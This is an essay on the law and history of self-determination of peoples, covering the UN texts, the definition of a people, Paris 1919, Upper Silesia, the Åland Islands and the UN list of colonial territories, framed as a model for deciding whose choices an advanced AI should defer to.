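# Self-determination of peoples in international law as a model for AI deference

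## The right of self-determination and who may hold it

Self-determination is the right of a people, under international law, to decide its own political future. States wrote the rule for themselves and one another, but the problem of deciding whose choice counts is general, and advanced AI raises it again. Suppose engineers build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and want it to defer to humans by letting their choices stand even when it could override them. The system has to settle whose choice counts before it can defer to anyone. If a national government orders a dam, the province around the river votes in favour, and the Indigenous community whose valley the reservoir would flood refuses, the system cannot let all three choices stand.

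In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a system a "genie" if it carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a "sovereign" if it pursues broad goals in the world on its own judgement. Designers must decide whose commands a genie should take and whose refusals should stop a sovereign. Even coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, needs a rule about whose wants to include.

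States have struggled since 1945 with the question of who may hold the right of self-determination. They have agreed in writing several times that "all peoples" hold it, but no treaty defines a people.

### What the texts grant, and to whom

Woodrow Wilson and Vladimir Lenin both championed self-determination during the First World War, mainly with Europe in mind, but it did not enter a general treaty until the Charter of the United Nations in 1945. Ouellet (2024), in *Decolonisation and Self-Determination à géométrie variable*, credits the Soviet Union with bringing the idea into the Charter. The Soviet role will matter when this report discusses which empires the rule spared.

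The United Nations Charter of 1945 mentions self-determination twice but does not grant it to anyone in particular. Article 1(2) lists friendly relations among nations as a purpose of the organisation, and bases those relations on "the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples". Article 55 repeats the phrase as a reason for members to cooperate on living standards, health and human rights. Both articles concern relations among nations, and neither specifies what a people may claim or from whom.

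Article 73 of the UN Charter covers colonies but does not use the word self-determination. Members that administer territories "whose peoples have not yet attained a full measure of self-government" recognise that the inhabitants' interests are paramount and accept a "sacred trust" to promote their well-being. They undertake to develop self-government at a pace that depends on each territory's stage of advancement, to take "due account" of the peoples' political aspirations, and to send the UN Secretary-General regular statistics. This makes the administering state a guardian that must care about what the inhabitants want but has a great deal of room to judge when they are ready to have it. A superintelligence could meet most of this standard without deferring to anyone.

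Fifteen years later, the UN General Assembly moved from guardianship to a right of self-determination in its *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), which lawyers cite as resolution 1514. Paragraph 2 gives "all peoples" this right, by which they "freely determine their political status" and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. Paragraph 3 rules out the guardian's best excuse for delay, a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness. Paragraph 5 calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of dependent territories, without conditions, in accordance with their freely expressed will. According to the United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, a chapter of the organisation's yearbook, 43 African and Asian countries sponsored the text, which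 passed by 89 votes to 0, with 9 abstentions. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed the subject for the agenda.

Under paragraph 6, any attempt to disrupt the national unity and territorial integrity of a country, in whole or in part, is incompatible with the Charter. This appears to conflict with paragraph 2, which allows every people to choose its status. International lawyers have used two readings to reconcile the paragraphs. On the first, a people is the whole population of a territory, so a country contains no second people that could leave. On the second, a people can exercise its right without leaving. Much of the law since 1960 consists of arguments over which reading applies.

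The General Assembly can generally only make recommendations, whereas treaties bind the states that join them. The right to self-determination entered human rights treaty law through two covenants that the Assembly adopted on the same day, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) and a companion covenant on civil and political rights. Both have the same Article 1. Its first paragraph repeats the right of "all peoples" almost word for word from the Assembly's 1960 declaration. The second adds control over natural wealth and a minimum protection: "In no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence."

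The third paragraph matters most for who holds the right. It obliges all the states parties to promote self-determination, "including" those that administer colonial territories. The word "including" suggests that the drafters saw colonies as one case of something wider, since it would be an odd choice if only colonial peoples held the right. The paragraph does not specify the other cases.

Ouellet reports that the United States and the United Kingdom treated self-determination as a political principle that became a legal right when the covenants came into force in 1976. The International Court of Justice put the date earlier, holding in 2019 that self-determination had been part of customary law since at least 1965. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states follow them in the belief that the law requires it.

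In October 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2625, a declaration on friendly relations among states, by consensus. It says that all peoples may determine their status "without external interference" and that every state has a duty to respect this right. A people may choose independence, free association with an existing state, integration into one, or any other status it freely decides on. Self-determination therefore need not mean independence, though politicians often speak as though the two were the same. The preamble also repeats the 1960 warning against disrupting a state's unity and territory, and a saving clause in the body of the resolution protects the territory of states whose government represents the whole people.

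None of these texts mentions Indigenous peoples, who have a historical tie to their land and an identity distinct from the society around them. The United Nations (2007) addressed them in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which 143 states voted for but which is not binding as a treaty is. Article 3 repeats the covenants' sentence on self-determination but replaces "all peoples" with "Indigenous peoples", so on its face it gives them the same right as everyone else. Under Article 4, they exercise that right through autonomy or self-government in their internal and local affairs, with the means to pay for it. Under Article 46(1), nobody may read the Declaration as "authorizing or encouraging" action that would dismember or impair the territory or political unity of a sovereign state.

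Lawyers distinguish external from internal self-determination. External self-determination is a people's choice of its international status from the options listed in resolution 2625. Internal self-determination is self-government or participation within an existing state, without a right to leave it. Barten (2015), in *What's In a Name?*, assigns Indigenous peoples the internal kind, which is the natural reading of Articles 4 and 46 together. Article 46 stops anyone from finding a right to secede in the Declaration, but it does not rule out an Indigenous people having that right from another source, for instance as the people of a colony.

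### Minorities

Minorities have a different kind of right from self-determination. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides that "persons belonging to such minorities" shall not be denied the right to enjoy their culture, practise their religion or use their language "in community with the other members of their group". The right belongs to individuals, although they exercise it together. The article forbids states to deny this right, but does not require them to give minorities a parliament or a police force.

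In the preamble to the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, reproduced in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Native Title Report 2009* (2009), the General Assembly recognised that Indigenous peoples possess "collective rights which are indispensable for their existence". Article 1 gives them human rights "as a collective or as individuals".

A people cannot, as a people, use the First Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to complain that someone else governs it. The protocol allows complaints only from individuals who claim to be victims of a violation, and only if their state has accepted the procedure and they have first tried the remedies available there. These complaints go to the Human Rights Committee, a panel of 18 experts.

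A group's rights therefore depend heavily on how it is classified, and the categories are loosely defined. Most lawyers start from the definition of a minority that Francesco Capotorti, a UN special rapporteur, proposed in 1977. He described a group smaller than the rest of a state's population and not dominant in it, whose members are nationals with ethnic, religious or linguistic traits of their own and some will to preserve them. This too is a working definition with no binding force, and Barten notes that the Human Rights Committee has rejected the requirement of nationality. States can also decline to apply it. France does not recognise the Bretons as a minority, although they fit Capotorti's description, and in practice whether a group receives minority rights depends on recognition by the state.

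The same group can be both a minority and a people. A UN working group on minorities took the view in 2005 that members of a national or ethnic group may claim minority rights as individuals and may base a claim on self-determination when they act together as a group. On that view, which legal description applies depends on what they are asking for. This is sensible, and it means that nobody can settle a claim to self-determination by pointing out that the claimants are a minority within a state, since almost all claimants are.

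### Two definitions of a people

The first definition is territorial. It treats everyone inside a border, usually that of a state or colony, as one people. The second is ethnocultural. It defines a people as a group that shares such things as culture, language and history, and sees itself as a people. The territory inside a border can contain several such groups, or only part of one.

The fullest official attempt at the second came from a meeting of experts that UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, convened in 1989. As Barten sets it out, their report of 1990 offers a description of a people and expressly declines to call it a definition. A people has some or all of these features in common:

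- a historical tradition
- racial or ethnic identity
- cultural homogeneity
- linguistic unity
- religious or ideological affinity
- a territorial connection
- an economic life

The group need not be large but must be more than "a mere association of individuals within the state". Its members must collectively think of themselves as a people or want others to see them as one. The group may also need institutions through which it can express this shared identity.

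The experts said a people has "some or all" of these features, but they set no minimum number and no order of importance. The legal scholar Jane Wright has objected that it is hard to think of a minority that would lack most of the features. UNESCO's General Conference never adopted the report. Governments had an obvious reason not to adopt it, since most of them rule over several groups that would qualify.

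The two definitions can lead to very different conclusions, as they do for Nigeria. It became independent in 1960 within the borders Britain had drawn, in line with *uti possidetis*, the rule that new states inherit the administrative borders they had before independence. On the territorial definition, the Nigerians were one people and made their choice in 1960. On the ethnocultural definition, the same population contained many peoples, including the Ibo, the Yoruba and the Hausa, each with its own language and history, and nobody had asked any of them separately. When the mainly Ibo east declared itself the independent state of Biafra in 1967, this was an attack on a people's territory under the territorial definition, but a people's first chance to decide under the ethnocultural one.

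The government settled the matter by winning a civil war. Barten quotes another scholar's remark that the Biafrans would have been a people had they won, and asks whether force determines who counts as a people. The remark comes uncomfortably close to describing how states behaved, but it fails as a definition because a right that appears only after victory protects nobody. The ethnocultural definition would not have given a clear result either, because Biafra had its own Efik, Ibibio and Ijaw populations, whose languages and histories were distinct from those of the Ibo. By the same test, their claim against Biafra was as good as Biafra's claim against Nigeria.

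In practice, decolonisation was territorial, and each colony counted as one people. The texts are less clear, since Article 73 of the Charter refers to "each territory and its peoples", in the plural, as does resolution 1541, which the Assembly adopted the day after resolution 1514. Barten takes this as a sign that the theory of self-determination always allowed for several peoples in one territory and that states departed from it in practice. The plural is fair evidence of the drafters' vocabulary but weaker evidence that they meant each of those peoples to choose separately, because neither text provides for more than one outcome per territory.

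A second weakness of the territorial definition is that someone has to decide which territories count. In the version Ouellet criticises, the only peoples with a right to independence are those that already have a state and those that live in colonies, and a territory is a colony only if the sea separates it from the power that rules it. Critics call this the salt-water test. It applied to the overseas empires of Britain, France and Portugal but not to the lands Russia had conquered across Asia, so the Soviet Union could campaign against colonialism in the General Assembly while keeping the territory the tsars had taken. China and the United States also benefited from the test. Ouellet objects that it is inconsistent, because if the wrong is one people's domination of another, it should not matter whether the sea separates them.

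That seems right, but the remedy Ouellet proposes is more doubtful. Ouellet favours a "national" definition, close to the ethnocultural one, and cites the 1990s, when the peoples of the former Soviet Union and its neighbours justified independence by self-determination and many states accepted that self-determination was at stake. But the Soviet successor states were the fifteen union republics, within their existing borders. The Chechens, who had their own language, history and very strong sense of identity, lived inside one of the fifteen and won no comparable recognition. The events of 1991 look at least as much like the territorial definition applied to a new set of internal borders.

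Barten concludes that the law needs both the territorial and the ethnocultural definition of a people, and points out that the ethnocultural one fits badly in Canada, the United States or Australia, where "the people" means the citizens, whatever their descent. Anyone can check the territorial definition on a map, but it lets a colonial surveyor decide who belongs together. The ethnocultural definition starts from what members of the group care about, but it gives overlapping answers and no way to choose between them.

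### Who decides who the people are

In *The Approach to Self-Government* (1956), the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote that Wilson's doctrine of letting the people decide sounded reasonable but was in fact ridiculous, because "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". He thought this problem went deeper than the lack of a definition.

A vote needs a roll of voters. If people dispute the roll, they might hold a vote on it, but that vote needs a roll too, and whoever draws up the second roll can often determine the result of the first vote. Every further vote raises the same problem, so something other than a vote must eventually settle the roll, such as an old border, a treaty, a court, an army, or a custom that nobody thought to question.

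The right still has value despite Jennings's objection. In many colonies the inhabitants and the outside world agreed well enough about who the people were, and the vote, where there was one, was meaningful. But the objection does show that an outsider cannot stay neutral by asking the people, because it must first decide who they are. A superintelligence that polled the province in the example of the dam would have taken a side before it counted any votes, and so would one that polled the valley or the nation.

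The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, sometimes rules on questions about self-determination, but peoples cannot bring cases there. Only states may appear in disputes before it, and only if they have consented to its jurisdiction, according to the Court's *The Court at a glance*. The General Assembly, the Security Council and certain other UN bodies may also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, which is a ruling on a question of law with no parties in the usual sense. A state cannot block such a request merely by withholding its consent. The Court's opinions on the Israeli barrier in the West Bank (2004), Kosovo's declaration of independence (2010) and the Chagos Archipelago (2019) all came from these requests.

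The drawback of an advisory opinion is that it is usually not binding. A judgment in a dispute between states binds those states, but the body that requests an advisory opinion usually decides what effect, if any, to give it. However, as vLex's *The International Court of Justice* notes, some instruments provide in advance that an opinion will be binding.

An advisory opinion does not directly bind states, but the international law it interprets does, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs explains in *What is an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice?* A government that rejects an opinion therefore disobeys no order of the Court, but it may still be breaking the law the judges described. After the opinion on the barrier, the General Assembly passed a resolution calling on Israel and every other member state to meet the obligations the Court had found.

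## Paris in 1919 and the Åland Islands

The Paris Peace Conference of 1919, where the victors of the First World War redrew the map of Europe, was the first large test of self-determination, the doctrine that Jennings called ridiculous. Wilson had set out American peace terms a year earlier in his *Speech on the Fourteen Points* (1918). The speech never uses the word self-determination, but several of its points express a similar idea. One called for an independent Polish state that would include the lands of "indisputably Polish populations" and have secure access to the sea. Those two aims conflicted because Danzig, the obvious port, was a German city.

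Wilson's "Fourteen Points" speech offered colonial peoples only an impartial adjustment of colonial claims, in which the interests of the inhabitants would have equal weight with the claims of the government in charge. An official in London or Paris could weigh those interests without asking the inhabitants what they wanted.

Wilson told Congress on 11 February 1918 that self-determination was "an imperative principle of action". The address, *President Wilson's Addendum to the Fourteen Points* (1918), also said that governments must stop bartering peoples and provinces as if they were "chattels and pawns in a game". Wilson added a condition that drew less attention, which was that the settlement should satisfy national aspirations only as far as it could without creating new discord or prolonging old discord.

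Robert Lansing, in *The Peace Negotiations* (1921), printed private notes he had made in Paris as Wilson's Secretary of State and fellow delegate. On 20 December 1918 he wrote: "When the President talks of 'self-determination' what unit has he in mind?" The unit could be a race, a territorial area or a community, and Lansing thought the principle dangerous until somebody chose one. Jennings made the same objection 38 years later. Ten days after that note, Lansing called the phrase "loaded with dynamite" and predicted that it would cost thousands of lives. He wondered what effect it would have on the Irish, the Indians, the Egyptians and the Muslims of Syria and Palestine, and how it could fit with Zionism, to which Wilson was practically committed.

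Lansing published after falling out with Wilson, and he admits that he never raised the subject with him. He also opposed the principle itself. He thought national safety should decide borders, with strategy usually first and ethnic ties last. Even if a reader rejects that ranking, his question about which unit self-determination applies to still needs an answer.

### Which claims got a hearing

The conference most favored national movements that had sided with the Allies. Poles, Czechs, Romanians and South Slavs gained new states or larger ones. The defeated did badly, and Lansing lists the cases. The treaties placed millions of Germans in Poland and Czechoslovakia. They gave Italy the Austrian Tyrol against the known will of nearly everyone there, and they denied Austria the right to unite with Germany, however unanimously its people might want it. When an article of Germany's new constitution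 provided for such a union, the Allies made Germany sign a protocol declaring the article void. China was on the winning side, but Japan still received the port of Kiao-Chau and economic control of Shantung.

Lansing concluded that self-determination was "a mere phrase" that nobody could apply in practice. His examples support a narrower conclusion, since the Allies could have held a vote in the Tyrol. They did not hold one because they had promised Italy a frontier in the Alps.

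The victors kept their own colonies off the agenda. They put Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces under "mandates", which individual victors administered under the supervision of the League of Nations, the international organisation founded at the conference. The League's founding charter, the Covenant, justified this by describing the inhabitants as not yet able to stand by themselves. Britain deported the Egyptian nationalist Saad Zaghloul to Malta in March 1919 to keep him from making Egypt's case abroad. By the time he reached Paris, the United States had recognised the British protectorate over Egypt.

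Japan, an ally and a great power, tried to write racial equality into the Covenant. Its first draft promised foreign nationals equal treatment regardless of race. Australia's prime minister, Billy Hughes, saw the proposal as a threat to his country's whites-only immigration policy and opposed it, with British support. Japan then cut the proposal down to a phrase in the preamble about the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. On 11 April 1919, the amendment won 11 of the 17 votes on the drafting commission. Wilson, who was in the chair, ruled that it had failed because the vote was not unanimous.

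Even the original version would have done nothing for the Koreans, who had protested against Japanese rule that March, because it protected foreigners and they were Japanese subjects. According to *Conceptualizing National Identity in Self-Determination Practice* (Pentassuglia, 2023), Wilson's proposal that the Covenant's preamble recognise equality between national minorities and majorities was also rejected. The Covenant did not mention self-determination.

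### The vote in Upper Silesia

The Allies held plebiscites in a few disputed border areas. The largest was in Upper Silesia, a coal and steel region of about two million people in south-eastern Germany, where the towns were mostly German and the countryside mostly Polish. The first draft of the Treaty of Versailles gave nearly all of it to Poland. Germany protested, the British prime minister David Lloyd George supported the protest, and the final treaty ordered a vote.

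An annex to Article 88 of the treaty defined the voters. They were men and women of at least 20 who fell into one of three groups:

- people born in the area, wherever they now lived
- residents who had settled there before a cut-off date, which the Allied commission running the vote would fix
- people whom the German authorities had expelled

This was a restricted electorate, a voter roll limited by birth, descent or length of residence. Similar limits would be disputed in New Caledonia and Western Sahara decades later. The Upper Silesian roll included people who had left for Berlin or the Ruhr years before and had no plans to return, but excluded recent arrivals who would have to live with the result. There was a case for such limits. Pentassuglia cites the jurist Robert Redslob, who complained in 1931 that plebiscites captured only a passing mood when the franchise ignored voters' attachment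 to the territory. But birthplace is a crude measure of attachment, and using it in Upper Silesia helped Germany, which won the great majority of the roughly 190,000 voters who came from outside.

On 20 March 1921 about 707,000 people voted for Germany and 479,000 for Poland, a split of roughly 60 to 40, on a turnout above 97 per cent. Germany would still have won without the outside voters, though much more narrowly.

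Germany claimed the whole region because of this majority, but the treaty had not promised all of it to the winner. The commission had to count the votes commune by commune and then recommend a frontier, taking into account the inhabitants' wishes and geographical and economic conditions. German-voting towns stood among Polish-voting villages, so no line could put everyone on the side they had chosen. The British and Italian commissioners drew a line that favoured Germany, and the French commissioner drew one that favoured Poland. Polish insurgents rose in May to force a decision, and the Allies referred the dispute to the League's Council, its executive body. In October 1921 Poland received about a third of the land, nearly half of the people and most of the mines and heavy industry.

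The outcome in Upper Silesia depended on the answer to Lansing's question about the unit. Germany had won the vote if the region counted as a whole, but Germany and Poland had each won parts of it if every commune counted separately. Pentassuglia quotes the historian Jörg Fisch's judgement that the basic decisions about territory after the war came from power and not from the wishes of peoples. That is fair for most of the settlement, but it slightly understates the effect of the vote in Upper Silesia, where Germany kept most of the land only because people had voted.

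### Minority treaties instead of statehood

Wherever the Allies drew the borders, millions of people would end up in another people's nation state. Instead of moving the borders, the Allies used minority treaties, which gave these people rights against their new governments. On 28 June 1919, the day the Treaty of Versailles was signed, Poland signed the treaty that became the model for the others. At the system's peak, sixteen states had such obligations.

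The Polish treaty began with citizenship, because a government that could choose its citizens could avoid the treaty's other obligations. German, Austrian, Hungarian and Russian nationals who habitually lived in the new Poland became Polish nationals automatically. They could opt for another nationality, but then had to move to that country within a year. Poland could, however, refuse citizenship to Germans who had settled there after January 1908. Pentassuglia reads this large exception as a concession to the idea of Poland as a nation in the cultural sense.

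The treaty protected the life, liberty and religion of all inhabitants. Polish nationals who belonged to racial, religious or linguistic minorities could use their language in private, in business, in the press and at public meetings, and could run schools and charities at their own expense. Where they formed a considerable proportion of a town or district, state primary schools had to teach their children in their own language, and their institutions were entitled to a fair share of public money. Nearly all of these rights belonged to individuals, as do those in Article 27 of the later covenant. The treaty gave no minority a parliament or a territory. Its closest provision to a collective power let Jewish communities appoint local committees to distribute the public money for Jewish schools.

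Poland accepted these duties as fundamental law that no later statute could override, and it could change them only with the consent of a majority of the League's Council. Any state on the Council could raise a breach and could also take Poland to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

The minorities themselves could do neither. Anyone could send a petition to Geneva, but it counted only as information. The League's secretariat checked that it met certain conditions, such as not demanding secession, and sent it to the accused government for comment. A committee of Council members, usually three, then read the petition and the reply in private and mostly tried to settle the matter by talking to the government. The petitioner had no hearing and no right to answer the government's reply.

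The Permanent Court took the treaties more seriously than many governments did. In 1923, as Pentassuglia recounts, Poland argued that Polish law alone should determine who was a citizen and so could claim the treaty's protection. The Court disagreed, reasoning that the system existed partly to stop new or enlarged states from refusing citizenship for racial, religious or linguistic reasons.

In 1928 the Court had to decide who belonged to a minority. Under a convention between Germany and Poland on the divided region of Upper Silesia, parents declared their child's language when they applied to a minority school, and officials could not verify or dispute the declaration. Polish officials believed that many Polish-speaking parents were choosing German schools for other reasons, and they struck out several thousand applications. The Court held that parents had to declare what they believed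 to be the fact, not just which school they wanted, but that officials had to accept the declaration either way. This left the rule against false declarations unenforceable. The Court accepted this as the lesser evil in a region where many families spoke both languages and an official inquiry into who was really German could easily become persecution.

Two years later the Court defined a whole group, the "community" referred to in a convention between Greece and Bulgaria on emigration. It described a community as people in a given place who have a race, religion, language and traditions of their own, and who are united by this identity in a sentiment of solidarity. The definition combines inherited traits with a will to keep them, much as the UNESCO experts' definition would in 1990. But, as Pentassuglia notes, the Court did not accept that Greece and Bulgaria could therefore settle the communities'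 affairs between themselves on ethnic lines.

The Court made its best-known statement on equality in a case about Albania, which had abolished all private schools in 1933. Albania told the League that the ban could not discriminate against the Greek minority because it applied to everyone. The Court rejected this argument in 1935. The ban had little effect on the majority, which had state schools in its own language, but it deprived the Greeks of the institutions that preserved their identity as Greeks. The Court said that equality in law forbids discrimination, but equality in fact may require different treatment for groups in different situations.

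By 1934 the League of Nations' system for protecting minorities was failing. On 13 September the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the League's Assembly that Poland would stop cooperating with supervision of its minorities until all states accepted the same duties. Five days later the Soviet Union joined the League, where it could have taken up the complaints of Poland's Ukrainians and Belarusians.

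Beck's complaint was self-serving but accurate. The great powers imposed minority treaties on states they could compel and largely avoided such duties themselves. Critics often describe this as the victors binding only the losers, but Poland, Romania and Greece were bound despite having been on the winning side. Italy accepted no minority treaty for the Tyrol and then suppressed German schooling there, and France accepted none for Alsace or Brittany. Germany, though defeated, had no such duties outside Upper Silesia.

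French premier Georges Clemenceau defended the arrangement in a letter to the Polish delegation in June 1919. He pointed out that the powers had long attached conditions to recognising new states, and argued that they owed something to the populations they were handing over. This reasoning justifies binding Poland, but it would also have applied to Italy.

The better defence is that supervision sometimes worked where nothing else did. Jews in most of Germany had no treaty to appeal to, but the Upper Silesian convention covered those in German Upper Silesia. In May 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish warehouse worker whose employer there had dismissed him, petitioned the League under the convention. The Nazi government backed down and suspended its anti-Jewish laws in the district until the convention expired in July 1937.

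### The Åland Islands

Åland is an archipelago in the Baltic between Sweden and Finland. In 1920 it had about 25,000 people, who spoke Swedish. Sweden had ruled the islands until 1809, when it ceded them to Russia along with Finland. The League of Nations' *Report of the International Committee of Jurists* (1920) describes what the islanders did when the Russian Empire fell apart. In August 1917 delegates from the islands' communes resolved to seek reunion with Sweden. On 31 December, a few weeks after Finland declared independence, more than 7,000 islanders voted for reunion. In a second vote in June 1919, about 95 per cent were in favour.

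Finland refused to recognise any plebiscite. In May 1920 it passed an autonomy law for the islands, and its prime minister travelled to Mariehamn, the main town, to explain it. The islanders' assembly declined to discuss the law and broke up. Sweden had already taken the dispute to the Paris conference. According to *The Aland Question and the Rights of Finland* (1920), a Finnish statement, the conference declined to deal with it, and Britain then referred it to the League.

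Finland first argued that the matter was domestic. The Covenant barred the Council from making recommendations in a dispute that international law left to one state alone. The Council asked three jurists, from France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, whether this was such a case.

The League of Nations jurists began by agreeing with Finland that self-determination, though important in political thought, had not become a rule of international law just because a few treaties recognized it. National groups had no right to leave a state "by the simple expression of a wish", and other states had no right to demand that they be allowed to leave. Each state could decide for itself whether to allow a plebiscite. The jurists expressly left open whether a "manifest and continued abuse of sovereign power" against part of a population would make the matter international, since neither side had alleged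 such abuse.

The jurists then found that the rule did not cover Finland's case, because it protected a state that was "definitively constituted" and Finland in 1917 was not. Revolution had scattered its parliament, civil war had split its army and police, and foreign troops were fighting on its soil. The jurists thought order began to return only around May 1918. They reasoned that the normal rules lose their basis while a state is forming or dissolving, and that self-determination can then apply. The islanders had made their wish known during that period. Finland had itself separated from Russia outside the ordinary law, so it could not invoke that law to impose a status on islanders who refused it. The Council could therefore act, though the jurists did not say that it should give the islands to Sweden. They thought geography and economics might favour a compromise that gave the minority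 extensive liberties.

*The Aaland Question* records that the Council accepted this view in September 1920, despite severe criticism from Finland's representative. The Council appointed three rapporteurs to recommend a solution.

The rapporteurs agreed that the Council could act, but for a different reason. In their 1921 report to the League of Nations, they held that Finland had been an autonomous state since 1809, with the islands inside its borders, so there had been no interval in which the islanders could choose their state. They considered the dispute international because it mattered for peace in the Baltic. On the merits, they treated the islanders as "a small fraction of a people", not on the same footing as a nation. They held that the Finns had a natural right to independence because they were a nation with a clear territory and Russia had persecuted them, whereas the islanders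 were a minority whom Finland had not oppressed. Letting minorities leave at their "good pleasure", they argued, would destroy order within states and bring anarchy between them.

They allowed separation only as "a last resort when the State lacks either the will or the power" to give a minority just and effective guarantees. Modern arguments for remedial secession, including those over Quebec and Kosovo, often start from this sentence.

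The jurists' theory makes a group's claim depend on timing. The islanders could be heard because they spoke up before the Finnish state had settled, but an identical group that waited ten years could not. The rapporteurs looked instead at how the group was treated, which seems the better test because a minority can't control the date of a revolution. But they relied heavily on the border of 1809, which a Russian conquest had produced, to decide who was a nation and who was a fraction of one. Pentassuglia observes that the rapporteurs spoke of the Finns almost as a people that existed before any politics, and never explained how the islanders' own identity fitted within the Finnish one.

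The League of Nations rapporteurs also found another possible electorate in Finland's Swedish speakers, who numbered about 350,000. Most of them opposed losing the islands because it would leave them weaker and more exposed to Finnish resentment. Some argued that it would be just to consult all of them before any vote on Åland. The question could therefore have been put to the islanders, the Swedish speakers or the whole of Finland, and the islanders would probably have lost both of the larger votes.

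Some of the rapporteurs' other reasons are hard to defend today. They thought it ungrateful to take territory from a country that had fought off Bolshevism. They also called the Finns "vindictive" and feared that Finns would take revenge on their Swedish-speaking neighbours if Finland lost the islands. This comes close to denying the islanders their choice because it would anger another group.

They nevertheless took the islanders' fear for their language seriously and proposed specific remedies:

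- Schools would teach only in Swedish.
- Local people and communes would have first refusal when an outsider tried to buy land.
- Newcomers would wait five years to vote.
- Finland would choose the governor from three names put forward by the islands' own council.

If Finland refused, the rapporteurs would advise a plebiscite on separation. This last resort was also a threat that gave Finland a strong reason to agree.

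On 24 June 1921 the Council recognised Finland's sovereignty, and Finland and Sweden agreed the guarantees within days. The final terms kept the substance of the proposals but changed some details. For example, Finland's president would try to agree on a governor with the speaker of the islands' parliament, and the parliament would supply a list of five names only if they could not agree. The *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (1921), which ten states concluded that October, separately addressed Sweden's worry about its security.

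The islands also gained the right to complain to the League if Finland broke its commitments. The League ceased to exist in 1946, and the United Nations did not take over its role as guarantor. Spiliopoulou (2025) describes the guarantees as "frozen" since then, because the UN did not reject them in 1950 but no institution runs the procedure for enforcing them.

Åland's autonomy has continued for eighty years since the end of the League of Nations, which guaranteed it. Finland replaced the original autonomy law in 1951 and again in 1991, giving the islands wider powers each time, and Swedish is still their only official language. Voting in island elections and buying land still depend largely on a regional citizenship, which newcomers can normally apply for after five years if they know Swedish. Danzig, Memel and Carpathian Ruthenia had autonomy arrangements from the same years but lost them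 before the League was dissolved. All three lay in the path of Germany, Hungary or the Soviet Union, whereas Sweden accepted the League's decision on Åland and Finland mostly kept to it. The islands also have a protection that does not depend on the League or the United Nations, because Finland cannot change the autonomy law without the consent of Åland's parliament.

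## The Chagos Islands and the United Nations list of territories

The League of Nations dealt with Åland as a single dispute, whereas the United Nations tried to settle in advance which peoples were colonial by keeping a list. In 1946 eight member states, including Britain, France, Belgium and the United States, named 72 territories under their rule that they considered non-self-governing. These states chose which of their own territories to list, and they could also stop reporting on them. United Nations records show that reports ceased for 21 of the territories. The General Assembly accepted this for Greenland, Alaska and Hawaii, but in other cases the governing state made the decision alone.

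Self-nomination stopped working after Portugal joined in 1955 and claimed to have no colonies, only overseas provinces. The Assembly responded with resolution 1541 of 15 December 1960, which sets out twelve principles for deciding when a state must report on a territory under Article 73 of the Charter. A state is presumed to have a duty to report on a territory that is "geographically separate" from the country that administers it and "distinct ethnically and/or culturally". The Assembly may then consider whether the political, economic and historical relationship arbitrarily keeps the territory subordinate. On the same day, the Assembly applied this test to Portugal's possessions, including Angola, Mozambique and Macau, and listed them over Portugal's objections.

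Resolution 1541 allows three outcomes: independence, free association with an independent state, or integration into one. The Assembly was most suspicious of integration, since a colonial power could use it to end a territory's colonial status in name only. Unlike independence, integration therefore required equal citizenship and an informed vote by universal adult suffrage, in a territory that already had free political institutions.

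### Belgium's argument

Belgium, which ruled the Congo, had argued in the years around 1950 that the list was far too short. Article 73 covers territories whose peoples do not fully govern themselves, and does not mention colonies or oceans. Belgian delegates pointed out that many independent states also ruled over such peoples, including the Indigenous peoples of the Amazon and the hill peoples of India. If Belgium had to report on the Congolese, they argued, Brazil and India should have to report on these groups.

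Latin American and Asian governments saw this as an attempt to embarrass the critics of colonialism, and they were partly right. Resolution 1541 ended the argument by declaring that the drafters of the Charter had in mind territories "then known to be of the colonial type". This is probably historically accurate, but it doesn't answer the objection to the salt-water test. Other states besides Belgium raised it too. Ouellet lists China, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Somalia among the states that at some time affirmed that colonialism could exist without a sea crossing.

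The timing also counted against Belgium's idea. When its delegates first made the argument, a government that ruled a listed territory faced little more than paperwork and criticism. After resolution 1514 in 1960, listing meant that the territory's people had a right to independence. Few governments with restive minorities would have accepted the Belgian reading if it gave those minorities the same right.

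### How territories join and leave the list

Ouellet describes a "constitutive" approach to self-determination, in which a colonial people is one that the UN General Assembly has identified as living in a non-self-governing territory. Critics object that this makes a people's existence depend on a majority vote in the Assembly, regardless of the facts. Changes to the list of territories since 1960 support their objection.

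France stopped reporting to the United Nations on New Caledonia in 1947, and the territory stayed off the list of non-self-governing territories for almost forty years. The General Assembly put it back in December 1986, by 89 votes to 24 with 34 abstentions, because of a campaign by Pacific island states and a violent conflict over independence. The territory's distance from France and the distinctness of its Indigenous Kanak people had not changed. The conflict later led France to restrict the voter roll.

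French Polynesia returned to the UN list in May 2013. Its pro-independence president, Oscar Temaru, had sought the listing, but his side lost the territorial election less than two weeks before the General Assembly acted. The new majority asked the UN not to go ahead, but the Assembly relisted the territory without a vote, while France stayed away. One can defend the decision because listing only keeps a choice open, and an election fought on many issues does not settle it, but the Assembly was still protecting a people's right to choose against the stated wishes of their elected representatives.

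The People's Republic of China took over China's UN seat in 1971, and within months it told the decolonisation committee that Hong Kong and Macau were Chinese territory under foreign occupation. In November 1972 the General Assembly endorsed their removal from the list of territories. Nobody consulted Hong Kong's roughly four million people about the removal, and Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997 without a vote on its status. If it had still been listed, resolution 1541 would have called for a vote on integration with China.

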